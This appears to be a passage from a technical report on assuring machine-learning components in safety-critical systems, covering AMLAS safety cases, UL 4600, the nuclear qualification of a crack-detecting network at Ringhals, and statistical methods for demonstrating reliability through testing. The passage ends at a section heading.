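Researchers at the University of York created a more detailed method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages, each with a template for part of the safety case. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims and end in evidence. The Adelard templates serve a similar purpose, but AMLAS also specifies which activities should produce the evidence. The paper illustrates the method with a network that detects road signs for a self-driving car.

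During scoping, engineers use the car's safety requirements to work out what the detector must contribute. They might estimate how many stop signs a careful driver misses per 1,000 miles, then calculate in how many camera frames the detector can miss a sign. In the example, the detector must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

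If engineers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame can still meet the 95 percent requirement. As with the pipeline detector, they would need a separate limit on misses in a row.

**Machine learning requirements.** Engineers next translate these requirements into terms they can use in training and testing. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This common score reflects missed objects, false detections and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones.

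The translation can lose part of the original meaning. If the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, a 10 percent error in the size of the box changes the estimate by roughly 8 metres when the sign is 80 metres away, but by about 1 metre at 10 metres. The overlap is the same in both cases, but only the nearer estimate meets the 1.2-metre limit. Paterson and colleagues recognise this type of problem and expect engineers to use distances calculated from the images to show that the score enforces the limit.

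The training and test data should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For relevance, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and contain signs found on UK roads. For accuracy, each box must enclose the whole stop sign, including any hidden part. For balance, the data should have equal numbers of each sign. For completeness, the data must include images covering every viable combination of the conditions in the robustness requirement.

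Those conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 100 images of each, the developer would need 172,800 images of stop signs alone, although some combinations will never occur. In the example, the engineers have too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They would then need to check that the detector responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

The example's images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that UK roads do not have. But Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so signs are usually on different sides of the road. A network could learn from the German images to expect stop signs on the right of the picture, and removing foreign signs would not correct that.

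During training, developers log their choices and reasons. In the example, they start from weights trained for a self-driving truck because they believe the scenes are similar enough. Training produces many networks that meet the requirements. The developers choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections, after considering what each error would make the car do.

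During verification, engineers test the chosen network on data collected and managed independently of its development. They should look for realistic cases likely to cause trouble, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They also increase the fog to find the level at which the detector stops meeting its requirement.

For some networks, engineers can prove that simulated fog below a certain level will not change the classification of any image in the verification set. This is stronger than testing a few fog levels, but the proof covers only those images and that mathematical model of fog. Paterson and colleagues add that methods for proving robustness to small changes do not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks.

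At deployment, the car's computer may need a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so engineers rerun the verification tests on that computer. They also record their assumptions about the hardware and the expected inputs, and plan how to monitor them. Monitoring can reveal that the original requirements were incomplete. When developers applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found in use that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue. This was a new hazard, so they had to return to the hazard analysis.

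### Complete on paper and wrong

A safety case can satisfy an auditor and still contain a false claim. The van's case has a claim, an argument and evidence, but an assessor who checks only for completeness and traceability might not notice that every brake test took place on a dry road. A good prompt list should expose that gap because wet roads are an obvious hazard, but it is much less likely to reveal that a network relies on stop signs being on the right.

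UL acknowledges that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and it states in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". The technical assessment by the developer's own experts is meant to catch errors that an audit misses, and the field indicators provide another safeguard. However, the experts may overlook the same problems as the rest of the team, and an indicator covers only what somebody thought to measure.

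In a mailing-list post titled *UL4600*, Chambers (2020) compared the standard and similar ones to a farmer shovelling dirt and old implements into a hole that turns out to be a sinkhole. He also called himself a big supporter of these standards and credited them with improving many software companies. The comparison is too harsh if it means the work is wasted, since the van's developer would probably fix the brake tests. It fits the network's unknown dependencies better, because a longer list of prompts does not reveal what the network has learned.

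Another criticism is that developers choose their own thresholds. UL leaves the acceptable level of risk to law and policy, which is reasonable, because a committee that includes developers and insurers has no mandate to decide how many deaths the public should accept. But according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, no mandatory US federal regulations apply specifically to autonomous vehicles, and companies follow UL 4600 voluntarily. The developer's own threshold therefore applies unless a state or a customer sets a limit.

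That figure may be too lenient. The car industry commonly defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, interprets this as "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and compares it to food that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible. A safety case at least forces the developer to write the threshold down, so an assessor or regulator who sees it can object.

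The hardest criticism to answer is that evidence about data does not limit what a network will do. The sign detector's developers could meet all their data requirements and still train a network that fails on an ordinary British road. Paterson and colleagues list related open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics, justify the four data properties on safety grounds, and monitor whether the evidence is still valid. Their stop sign example is only an illustration, and they are still evaluating whether AMLAS produces clear safety cases in practice.

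Koopman offered a partial solution in 2018 that relies less on the data. A learned "doer" controls the vehicle's normal behaviour, while a "checker" made of traditional software steps in when the vehicle approaches an unsafe state. Because safety depends entirely on the checker, engineers can hold it to a strict standard and the doer to a weaker one. The pipeline vehicle's echo sounder works this way.

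The arrangement works only if the checker can recognise danger without the network. A distance sensor can show that the van is about to hit a parked car, but not that it should stop at the next junction. For that, the checker would need a reliable map of stop signs. Where the checker has no independent source of the information it needs, the safety case still depends on the network and on the argument that its data were good enough.

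### What developers have published

Outsiders have a hard time judging how well UL 4600 works in practice because developers do not have to publish their safety cases. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessment report describes how far the developer conforms to the standard but does not include the contents of the safety case. Mobility Engineering quotes Koopman as saying that only "the people in the room" know when an assessor has signed off.

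UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes UL 4600, reports on one page that vehicle manufacturers and taxi companies have worked to create safety cases using the standard, but does not name them there. In 2020 Fratrik and Nneji listed 13 industry supporters, including Aurora, Baidu, Nissan, Uber's self-driving division and the insurer Munich Re. A company can support a standard without conforming to it, so the list is weak evidence that these companies use UL 4600.

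Some developers have published parts of their approach. Uber's division released its safety case framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 came out. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites an account of how Waymo builds a safety case, a 2022 safety report from Cruise, and Aurora's description of its safety case framework. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), manufacturers often use text-based safety reports for this purpose. A framework can show what a company intends to argue, but outsiders also need the test results and the reasons for the thresholds to judge whether the argument succeeds.

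Academic safety cases can be more open. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. The data requirements are public, as is a table linking them to the safety requirements. One data requirement is that every image with pedestrians must contain exactly one. A reader considering the brake for a busy street can see that these images include no groups and ask for more evidence. If the safety case were confidential, only the developer and the assessor could notice this.

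The Tempe crash does not show whether UL 4600 would have prevented a death, since it happened two years before the first edition and 16 months before Uber published its framework. Investigators of a later crash could learn more if they obtained the developer's safety case. They could check whether the case covered the circumstances, which claim turned out to be false, and whether an indicator had already crossed its threshold. If one had, the developer had a warning and did not act on it in time. If the case did not cover the circumstances, other developers could add them to their own lists.

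## Has a neural network passed a structured qualification?

Developers of driverless cars keep most of their safety cases confidential, but the nuclear industry has described one qualification of a neural network in some detail. After trials on metal samples with known flaws, the Swedish Qualification Centre qualified a network to search for cracks in ultrasonic data from the lid of a reactor. Analysts at Ringhals, a Swedish nuclear power station, used it on such data in June 2025. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), no earlier AI application in a nuclear power plant had required regulatory approval. The journal belongs to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit that helped develop the network, so its account is not independent.

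### Searching for cracks with sound

The lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 openings, called head penetrations, for the metal tubes through which operators control the reactor. Heat and pressure can crack the metal there. During a shutdown, inspectors move a probe over the inside of each penetration. The probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and records the waves that return. The tip of a crack scatters some of the sound, which appears as an arc in the recorded image. A crack on the inner surface can also disturb the wave that travels directly along that surface.

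An analyst then searches the recordings. The data from one lid are equivalent to a four-mile strip, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch needs a closer look. Analysts work in shifts around the clock while the reactor is offline, and few people can concentrate on such a task for hours. In its 2022 technical brief *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections*, EPRI described a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misjudged cracks in several inspections in a row.

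### The European qualification method

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) first published a method for qualifying such inspections in 1995. The current edition, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), bases qualification on a written technical justification and practical trials. The justification contains evidence that the inspection will work, such as laboratory results, computer models, physical reasoning and experience at other plants.

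The plant operator specifies the component, the flaws the inspection must find and the performance it must reach. A qualification body assesses the documents, plans the trials and issues a certificate. The regulator can use the certificate as evidence but makes its own decision. Sweden has made such qualification compulsory for some components. Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, an older set of requirements from the Swedish plant operators, quotes a national rule that plants must examine reactor pressure vessels with qualified inspection systems.

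For the trials, engineers make metal test pieces with deliberate flaws. In an open trial, the inspectors may know where the flaws are, and they have to explain their results in detail. In a blind trial, they have to find the flaws without knowing where they are. Realistic test pieces are expensive and can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur, so engineers include "worst-case" flaws, which they expect to be the hardest to find.

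The technical justification then extends the results to untested flaws. For example, if a small crack at an awkward angle returns a clear signal, engineers can use the physics of sound to argue that a larger crack at a better angle will too. The corrosion model serves the same purpose for the valve, but the pipeline detector has no equivalent.

ENIQ also requires the plant operator to specify the types and positions of the flaws; otherwise, "no inspection qualification is possible". An operator could therefore qualify a search for fatigue cracks in a particular weld, but not a general search for flaws in it.

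### Probability of detection

Engineers often describe an inspection by its probability of detection (POD), the chance that it finds a flaw of a given size. They test it on many flaws, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve such as

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ ln a)),

where a is the size of the flaw and b₀ and b₁ are constants that the fit determines. With b₀ = −2 and b₁ = 4, the inspection would find about 12 percent of 1 mm flaws, 68 percent of 2 mm flaws and 92 percent of 3 mm flaws. Aerospace and oil companies often use a "90/95" requirement, as Virkkunen (2025), in *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia*, notes. It refers to the flaw size at which engineers are 95 percent confident that the POD is at least 90 percent, and they need enough test flaws to support that confidence.

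The curve is useful only if a flaw's size largely determines whether an inspection finds it, which is not always true. For *Virtual round robin 2* (2023), Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama sent volunteer inspectors ultrasonic data from a dissimilar metal weld. Such a weld joins two different metals, and its coarse structure bends and scatters sound. The researchers had recorded the signals of cracks in separate test pieces and copied them into the data from this weld, a technique known as virtual flaws, so they could test 65 flaws without manufacturing 65 cracks.

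Each of the five sets of results contained between 16 and 52 correct detections and between 3 and 18 false calls (reports of flaws that do not exist). The POD curves did not clearly rise with flaw size. Inspectors tended to miss flaws that appeared at only a few of the many beam angles, including some large ones that were obvious once pointed out.

A neural network found 64 of the 65 flaws and made 23 false calls. It had an advantage over the inspectors because it processed every beam angle the same way. The one flaw it missed was not among the smallest.

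The comparison has several weaknesses. People had downloaded the data 23 times but returned only five sets of results. Some virtual flaws came from the same physical cracks that the network's developers had used, although the researchers expected this to have little effect. Virkkunen is the chief executive of Trueflaw, the Finnish company that developed the network with EPRI, and Siljama works there. Still, the human results varied widely, which is a good reason to compare a network with real inspectors rather than with a perfect one.

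### What Recommended Practice 13 changes

ENIQ gives its advice on neural networks and other learned components in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), which is number 13 in its series of recommended practices. The 2026 edition of the general method is the first to list it. ENIQ considers most of the qualification process the same as for any other inspection, but recommends several changes.

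Developers must freeze the model before qualification, and the qualification body can then treat it like any other software package. This excludes models that keep learning, though ENIQ suggests that a second copy could learn from new inspections in the background and then go through qualification as the next version.

ENIQ expects developers to describe the algorithm and the data, and to measure performance with suitable statistics such as POD, rather than justify every parameter of a model by physical reasoning. The training data must cover the inspection target, include representative examples of both flawed and unflawed metal, and contain no bias that would harm the results. Engineers can still use physical reasoning to show that sound will reach a crack and return, or that simulated signals are realistic.

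In an ordinary qualification, engineers can test a few difficult flaws and use physics to argue that the inspection will also find easier ones. The flaws that are difficult for a network may be different, as the result from the dissimilar metal weld suggests, so success on a difficult flaw is weaker evidence that the network will find the others. ENIQ therefore warns that qualifying a network may require more test flaws.

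An open trial normally tests the procedure, and a blind trial tests the person who carries it out. This distinction is less clear for a neural network, so ENIQ recommends a single blind trial on data not used in development. The trial also serves as a final check for overfitting, which ENIQ treats as an additional failure mode. An overfitted network can miss a signal that any human inspector would recognise.

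A type of flaw that was rare in the training data may be a worst case for the network even if people find it easily. Engineers can identify such flaws by comparing the training data with the list of flaws that the operator has to provide anyway. This comparison would not reveal that the network depends on a background feature that nobody listed.

ENIQ expects distribution shift to show up first as a rise in false calls, because most inspected metal is sound and there are far more opportunities for false calls than for missed flaws. Plants can monitor false calls as an early warning without knowing whether any flaws were missed.

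ENIQ also concludes that a network needs qualification however people use it, even when an analyst still examines all the data, because the network's output may influence the analyst. EPRI (2025), by contrast, tells power companies that they need no qualification to use its tool as a backup. ENIQ's more cautious position seems justified unless the analyst finishes before seeing the network's output, since an analyst who knows that the network found nothing may look less carefully.

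### Trials before Ringhals

According to Virkkunen, Trueflaw developed the network for head penetrations in 2020, and by 2021 the network had found all the flaws in a set of qualification data. The developers trained it on data from retired reactor vessels, inspections of new vessels and test pieces with known flaws. The available data contained only cracks that ran along the tube, so the developers used virtual flaws to add cracks running around it.

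The network flags suspicious regions, and a qualified analyst decides whether the metal has a crack. In early 2022, a team from EPRI and its contractor tried this at a US plant in parallel with the official inspection, with no contact between the two groups of analysts. The network flagged about 5 percent of the data from the previous shutdown. The team's analysts finished in four hours and estimated that the same work would have taken nearly three days without the network.

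Many of the flags came from a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the network on site with three files from the previous shutdown, checked that it still detected the flaws in a set of benchmark data, and reduced the flagged share to 2 percent. On the new data from 78 penetrations, analysts had to review 463 feet of the 4.4-mile strip, and they reached the same results as the official inspection. About 13 percent of the flags had no identifiable cause in the tube. Most of the others marked welds or mechanical features that an analyst should look at anyway.

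EPRI also ran a mock qualification with more than five times the data that a US procedure qualification normally requires. The network flagged every flawed region, but it flagged between 13 and 59 percent of the data, a much larger share than at the plant. EPRI attributes this to the large number of flaws in the test pieces, which is plausible. Still, catching every flaw is easier for a network that flags more than half of the data than for one that flags 2 percent.

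Another EPRI test supports the idea that false calls can serve as an early warning. The network received data from the US plant where analysts had missed cracks. Most of this data was recorded with a setup that was rare in the training data. The network flagged 13 percent of the data, including every flawed region. An operator who expected 2 percent would have noticed the difference and could have investigated.

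### The qualification at Ringhals

Vattenfall, the power company that runs Ringhals, wanted to shorten its shutdowns, so it planned to let the network screen all the data before any analyst saw them. Leif Esp, the EPRI manager who worked with Vattenfall, considered this "kind of an aggressive first step". *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, names Wesdyne as the company that carried out the inspection. It dates the first use to 3 June 2025, while Virkkunen's slides put both the qualification and the first inspection in May.

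Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI sent the ones it had made for US plants. The Swedish qualification body reviewed and approved them. The Swedish process kept the open and blind trials separate, although ENIQ recommends combining them for a learned component.

In the blind trial, the network had to flag every known flaw before the analysts could review any data. It did so, and the analysts then received the flagged regions and the full dataset. Esp told EPRI Journal that everyone who took the test passed. The qualification therefore covered the network and the analysts together, and the analysts made the final decisions.

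Vattenfall used the system in two consecutive shutdowns at two of the station's reactors. At first the analysts did not trust the network and checked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident it was not missing anything, and in the second shutdown they relied on it from the start. Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* reports that the method cut the effort of reviewing data at Ringhals Unit 3 by up to 95 percent.

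The analysts' double-checking could reveal a missed crack only if the lid had a crack, and EPRI Journal does not report whether it had any. Most of the evidence that the network detects cracks must therefore come from the trials. EPRI Journal gives neither the number of flaws in the blind trial nor the share of data that the network flagged. Without the number of flaws, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the 100 percent requirement was. A qualification body must keep the locations of flaws secret if it is to reuse test pieces in blind trials, but publishing the number of flaws would reveal little.

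EPRI also supplied the network and the test pieces, so it was important for the developers to keep data from the blind trial out of training, as ENIQ requires. SQC was in a position to check this, but EPRI does not explain in its published account how anyone did.

### Tests for the US regulator

Two US national laboratories have tested similar technology for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These tests are separate from the Ringhals qualification and used a different Trueflaw model, for dissimilar metal welds. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, ran the model on data from test pieces at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Most of the flaws were cracks made by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal. A senior inspector compared each of the model's reports with the known flaws.

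The model found 92.5 percent of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Its precision was 0.44, meaning that 44 percent of its reports were correct, so it made about 47 false calls alongside the 37 detections. The slides also give a "false call probability" of 44 percent, which must be a different quantity, because 56 percent of the reports were false.

A newer version found all the flaws but made more false calls. Elen's later poster, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, reports the same pattern and lists the high false call rate as a limitation. This may be a reasonable trade-off, since an analyst can dismiss a false call but cannot find a crack that nobody looks at. But a weld in service usually has far fewer flaws than a test piece, so almost every call would be false, and analysts might begin to dismiss calls too quickly.

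### A score of 73 percent for finding nothing

Elen and colleagues also describe a separate experiment with a research network, which they trained on images from a stainless steel plate with four long saw cuts and tested on images from a section of pipe with three cracks. The network classified all 480 test images as free of flaws. It missed all 128 images with flaws, but its accuracy was still 73 percent because the other 352 images had none. The commercial model's accuracy was only 42 percent because the researchers calculated it without counting any correct "no flaw" answers.

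The failure shows how much results can depend on the choice of test piece. A network trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flaw images from another pipe section and made no false calls. That pipe contained cracks as well as saw cuts, so the difference between cracks and cuts does not fully explain the failure. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained models on one of four weld specimens and tested them on the other three. They report good results after carefully choosing how to process the data. Models can therefore transfer between specimens, but engineers have to test this each time.

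The experiment also shows that monitoring false calls can fail as an early warning, because the network missed every flaw image without making a single false call. ENIQ's warning sign is still worth monitoring, since it worked on the unusual setup at the US plant, but a low false call rate is not evidence that a network is finding flaws. A plant could check for missed flaws by regularly inserting virtual flaws into new data and counting how many the network flags. The virtual flaws would have to be realistic. In the study of human inspectors, everyone found both of the computer-simulated flaws, which seem to be easier to detect than real cracks.

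### Why the task suits qualification

The network at Ringhals had a narrow task. The operator could specify the component and the flaws in advance, and inspectors collected the data with a fixed procedure and calibrated equipment. If the probe or its settings changed, the qualification body would have to assess the change. The pipeline vehicle's operator can keep the camera the same but can't control the sand, mussels or fishing nets in front of it.

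Engineers can also create the rare defects that a reactor inspection looks for. Cracks seldom occur in reactor lids, but a manufacturer can put dozens of them into test pieces and confirm their size by cutting some of the pieces open. For the pipeline detector, engineers could bury a pipe in a test tank, but they could not manufacture a representative sample of seabeds, just as carmakers cannot build a representative sample of streets.

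False alarms also do unusually little harm in this case. When the network flags sound metal, an analyst loses a few minutes, so the developers could set it to flag anything remotely suspicious and still save most of the analysts' time. Developers of an emergency brake cannot do this, because braking for a false obstacle may cause a collision. The pipeline detector is in between, since a false detection may only waste time or may make the vehicle hit something.

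The network's output also triggers no immediate action. The reactor is offline, and an analyst can return to any part of the recorded data. A vehicle without a pilot lacks this safeguard, but it protects mainly against false calls. If analysts look only at flagged regions, they will probably miss a crack in an unflagged one, and ENIQ accepts that the model is then responsible for the unflagged regions.

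The nuclear industry had test pieces, qualification bodies and pass criteria for human analysts before anyone proposed using a neural network, so SQC could adapt an established exam. No equivalent exam exists for recognising a pipeline on the seabed, and people would have to build the test set and agree on the pass criteria before testing a detector this way.

The closest match on the pipeline vehicle would be a network that screens the recorded images for pipe damage after each mission, rather than one that steers. An inspector could then review the parts it flagged. The operator could list the types of damage, photograph damaged pipe sections in a tank and at sea, and tolerate many false calls. Murky water and marine growth would still make the images more varied than ultrasonic data from a reactor lid, so the trials would need more kinds of background. But if the network missed a dent,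 an inspector could still find it on the recording.

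## How much testing would show that a learned component is reliable?

EPRI Journal reported that the Ringhals network flagged every flaw in its blind trial, but not how many flaws the trial contained. A network that misses a third of all flaws still has a 30 percent chance of finding three out of three, so a perfect score means little without the number of flaws tested. Engineers can calculate how many test cases are needed to support a reliability claim, but the calculation relies on two conditions that are hard for learned components to meet.

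### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers reject any value of p that would make this chance smaller than a set threshold, usually 5 percent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

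To claim with 95 percent confidence that a detector finds at least 90 percent of pipes, engineers need 29 hits in 29 trials, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. This is also the smallest test without a miss that meets the "90/95" requirement for finding flaws in metal. A test that allows one miss needs 46 trials. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions when the component must act), engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 47,000 with one.

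The 95 percent confidence level limits the chance that software worse than the claim would pass every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is not the probability that this particular detector meets the claim. Of 100 detectors that each find just under 90 percent of pipes, about five would pass the 29-trial test. A supplier that submitted five such detectors, each tested on new images, would have about a 21 percent chance of at least one passing.

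A good detector can also fail the test. One that finds 95 percent of pipes has only a 23 percent chance of 29 hits in a row, and a detector needs to find about 99.6 percent to have a 90 percent chance of passing. Suppliers therefore have to build a detector that is much better than they claim, or pay for a longer test that allows some misses.

### Very low failure rates

The National Academies committee gave 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. If this is a failure rate per hour, engineers would need 3 billion hours of failure-free testing to demonstrate it. One vehicle running day and night would take about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about 340 years.

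Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe how earlier researchers used this argument to conclude that testing alone cannot establish "ultra-high reliability". They also discuss a study of self-driving cars by RAND, an American research organisation. US drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. The same arithmetic applies to ISO's method for false braking, where confirming a 200,000 km target with 95 percent confidence would take about 600,000 km.

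Makers of ordinary safety-critical software face this limit too, and they make up for it with other evidence, such as traceable requirements and reviewed code. But Zhao and colleagues point out that most established assurance methods cannot be used with machine learning. Engineers therefore have to rely more on testing for learned components, although testing is no better at showing very low failure rates for them than for ordinary software.

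Less demanding claims are practical to test. A pipeline vehicle that takes two images per second would collect 30,000 in about four hours. Those images could support a claim of one failure in 10,000, but only if they count as 30,000 trials, which is uncertain.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it, and Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after the tests. The updated distribution gives the probability that the claim is true, which the classical calculation does not give.

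This probability depends on the prior, which can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) calls any particular choice of distribution questionable when a safety-critical system has little or no failure data. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as "90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million". It then finds which of the priors that fit this belief gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

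Suppose an assessor with that belief wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, out of 100 detectors with the same credentials, 90 fail once in a million demands and the other 10 fail slightly more than once in 10,000. After about 7,550 demands, roughly 89 of the good detectors and 4.7 of the bad ones would not have failed. About 95 percent of those would meet the claim, so the assessor needs only a quarter of the 30,000 demands in the classical test.

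The same calculation requires about 52,000 demands if prior confidence is 10 percent instead of 90, and none if it is 95 percent, because the assessor is already confident enough. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor who was 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers needed 69 million fatality-free miles to claim that they were at least as safe as human drivers, while one who was 10 percent confident needed 476 million.

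Zhao and colleagues suggest that such strong prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual ways. On the pipeline vehicle, the echo sounder could justify confidence that the vehicle won't hit the pipe, but it gives no reason to believe that the detector will find the pipe. Prior evidence for that claim is the hardest to obtain.

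The method is also strict after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, after one fatality, the assessor with 90 percent prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles. A Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start would need 1.15 billion. The first figure is higher because the method always uses the most pessimistic prior that fits the assessor's stated belief. This is reasonable when an optimistic mistake could kill people, but may be excessive for a detector whose failure would only mean repeating an inspection.

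An operator may care less about a failure rate than about whether the next 100 missions will finish without failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. It assumes that trials are independent, which the operator still has to justify.

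### Tests that match real use

Both the classical and the Bayesian calculations assume that the trials follow the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) requires a test to produce each case with the same probability as real operation does. An operating envelope might state that the vehicle can work in visibility from three to ten metres, but engineers also need to know how often visibility is close to three metres.

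Suppose the detector makes no errors on 30,000 independent images, of which 300 show buried pipe. On a route with the same mix, engineers can claim a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. For buried pipe alone they have only 300 trials, so they can claim a failure rate below about 1 percent. If half of the next route is buried, failures on buried pipe alone could affect up to one in 200 images. The claim is then 50 times weaker, even though the detector and the test results are the same.

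*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. By a simple weighted average, GPT-4o would answer about 84 percent of questions correctly for a user whose work is 80 percent like the first test and 20 percent like the second, and about 62 percent for a user with the opposite mix. These mixes are invented, and the paper's own mixes were also illustrative, because nobody had measured what users actually asked.

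The pipeline operator is in a better position, since surveys can show how much of a route is buried. But the profile also has to include features that nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the sand. Engineers can avoid this problem by drawing test images at random from real missions, as long as future missions resemble past ones. People then have to label the images, and rare conditions will still be rare in the sample.

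Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence from one place counts in another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough for its assessor to claim that it is as safe as a human driver there, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no less safe there, the car needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, the car needs about 19 million more, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong prior belief applied only to the first city.

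In that example, if the assessor's confidence that the new city is no worse is 10 percent or less, the method gives no support to the claim. An operator moving a detector from clear water to the North Sea would probably have confidence this low, because there is little reason to think that detection is no harder in murkier water. The operator would need to assess the detector afresh for the new route.

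### Failures that come in runs

The trials must also be independent. Consecutive images from a moving vehicle show almost the same stretch of pipe, so if the detector fails on one, it will probably fail on the next. Salako and Zhao describe how software can fail repeatedly when its inputs enter a region that causes errors and stay there for a while. Failures can also recur because an error leaves the software in a bad state, or because conditions get steadily worse, as in a storm.

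They describe such failures with two numbers: x is the overall probability of failure, and λ is the probability that one failure follows another. If the trials are independent, λ equals x. If failures cluster, λ is larger, and the chance of n successes in a row becomes

(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose the detector misses the pipe in one image out of 10,000, and 99 percent of misses are followed by another. Gaps in detection last 100 images on average, or 50 seconds at two images per second, and a new gap starts about once in a million images. To rule out a failure rate this high, engineers need about 3 million images without a miss, 100 times as many as the simple bound gives. The vehicle would have to collect images for 17 days instead of four hours.

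Errors may also depend on the pipeline as a whole, for example if the detector cannot handle one type of coating. Each pipeline then counts as roughly one trial, however many images it provides. If the detector works on five pipelines chosen at random from those the operator might inspect, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail on fewer than 45 percent of all those the operator might inspect. To claim fewer than 10 percent, they would need it to work on all of 29 randomly chosen pipelines. This partly answers whether five pipelines are enough for a qualification plan, although few developers have access to 29.

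An assessor may not know whether failures cluster. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, wants to claim 1 in 10,000, and has some doubt that test outcomes are independent. As tests succeed, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises, but after enough successes it falls. A very long run without failures might mean that the software is good, that the tests were unusually easy, or that the test equipment failed to detect errors. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, because they are evidence against clustering.

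Confidence does not fall in this way for simple software that may contain no faults, but it still has a ceiling. If an assessor is 70 percent confident that the software is fault-free and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that failures cluster, worst-case confidence in the claim cannot rise above about 87.5 percent, however long the test. Salako and Zhao do not apply this exception to self-driving cars, because the cars' machine learning cannot be expected to be fault-free. The pipeline detector cannot be expected to be fault-free either.

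These results describe the most pessimistic position an assessor could reasonably hold. An engineer with good evidence that the tests were varied and correctly labelled could justify more confidence. But the results show that adding more images of the same kind does little to remove doubt about whether the images are independent.

Another approach models the dependence directly. Asaadi, Denney and Pai did this in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) for an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using a wing-mounted camera, and a conventional controller steers. Their model links the aircraft's true position at each moment to its previous position and to the network's earlier estimates. It gives the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centreline and can forecast it a short time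 ahead.

This approach suits a moving vehicle better than treating each image as a separate trial, because an error matters because of how it affects the vehicle's path. But the researchers built the model with data from a flight simulator, and they used a second learned model to estimate true position from images. They trained it on images from the same simulated environments that developers had used for the network, so an unfamiliar runway could cause errors in both the network and the second model.

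### Dividing the inputs into cells

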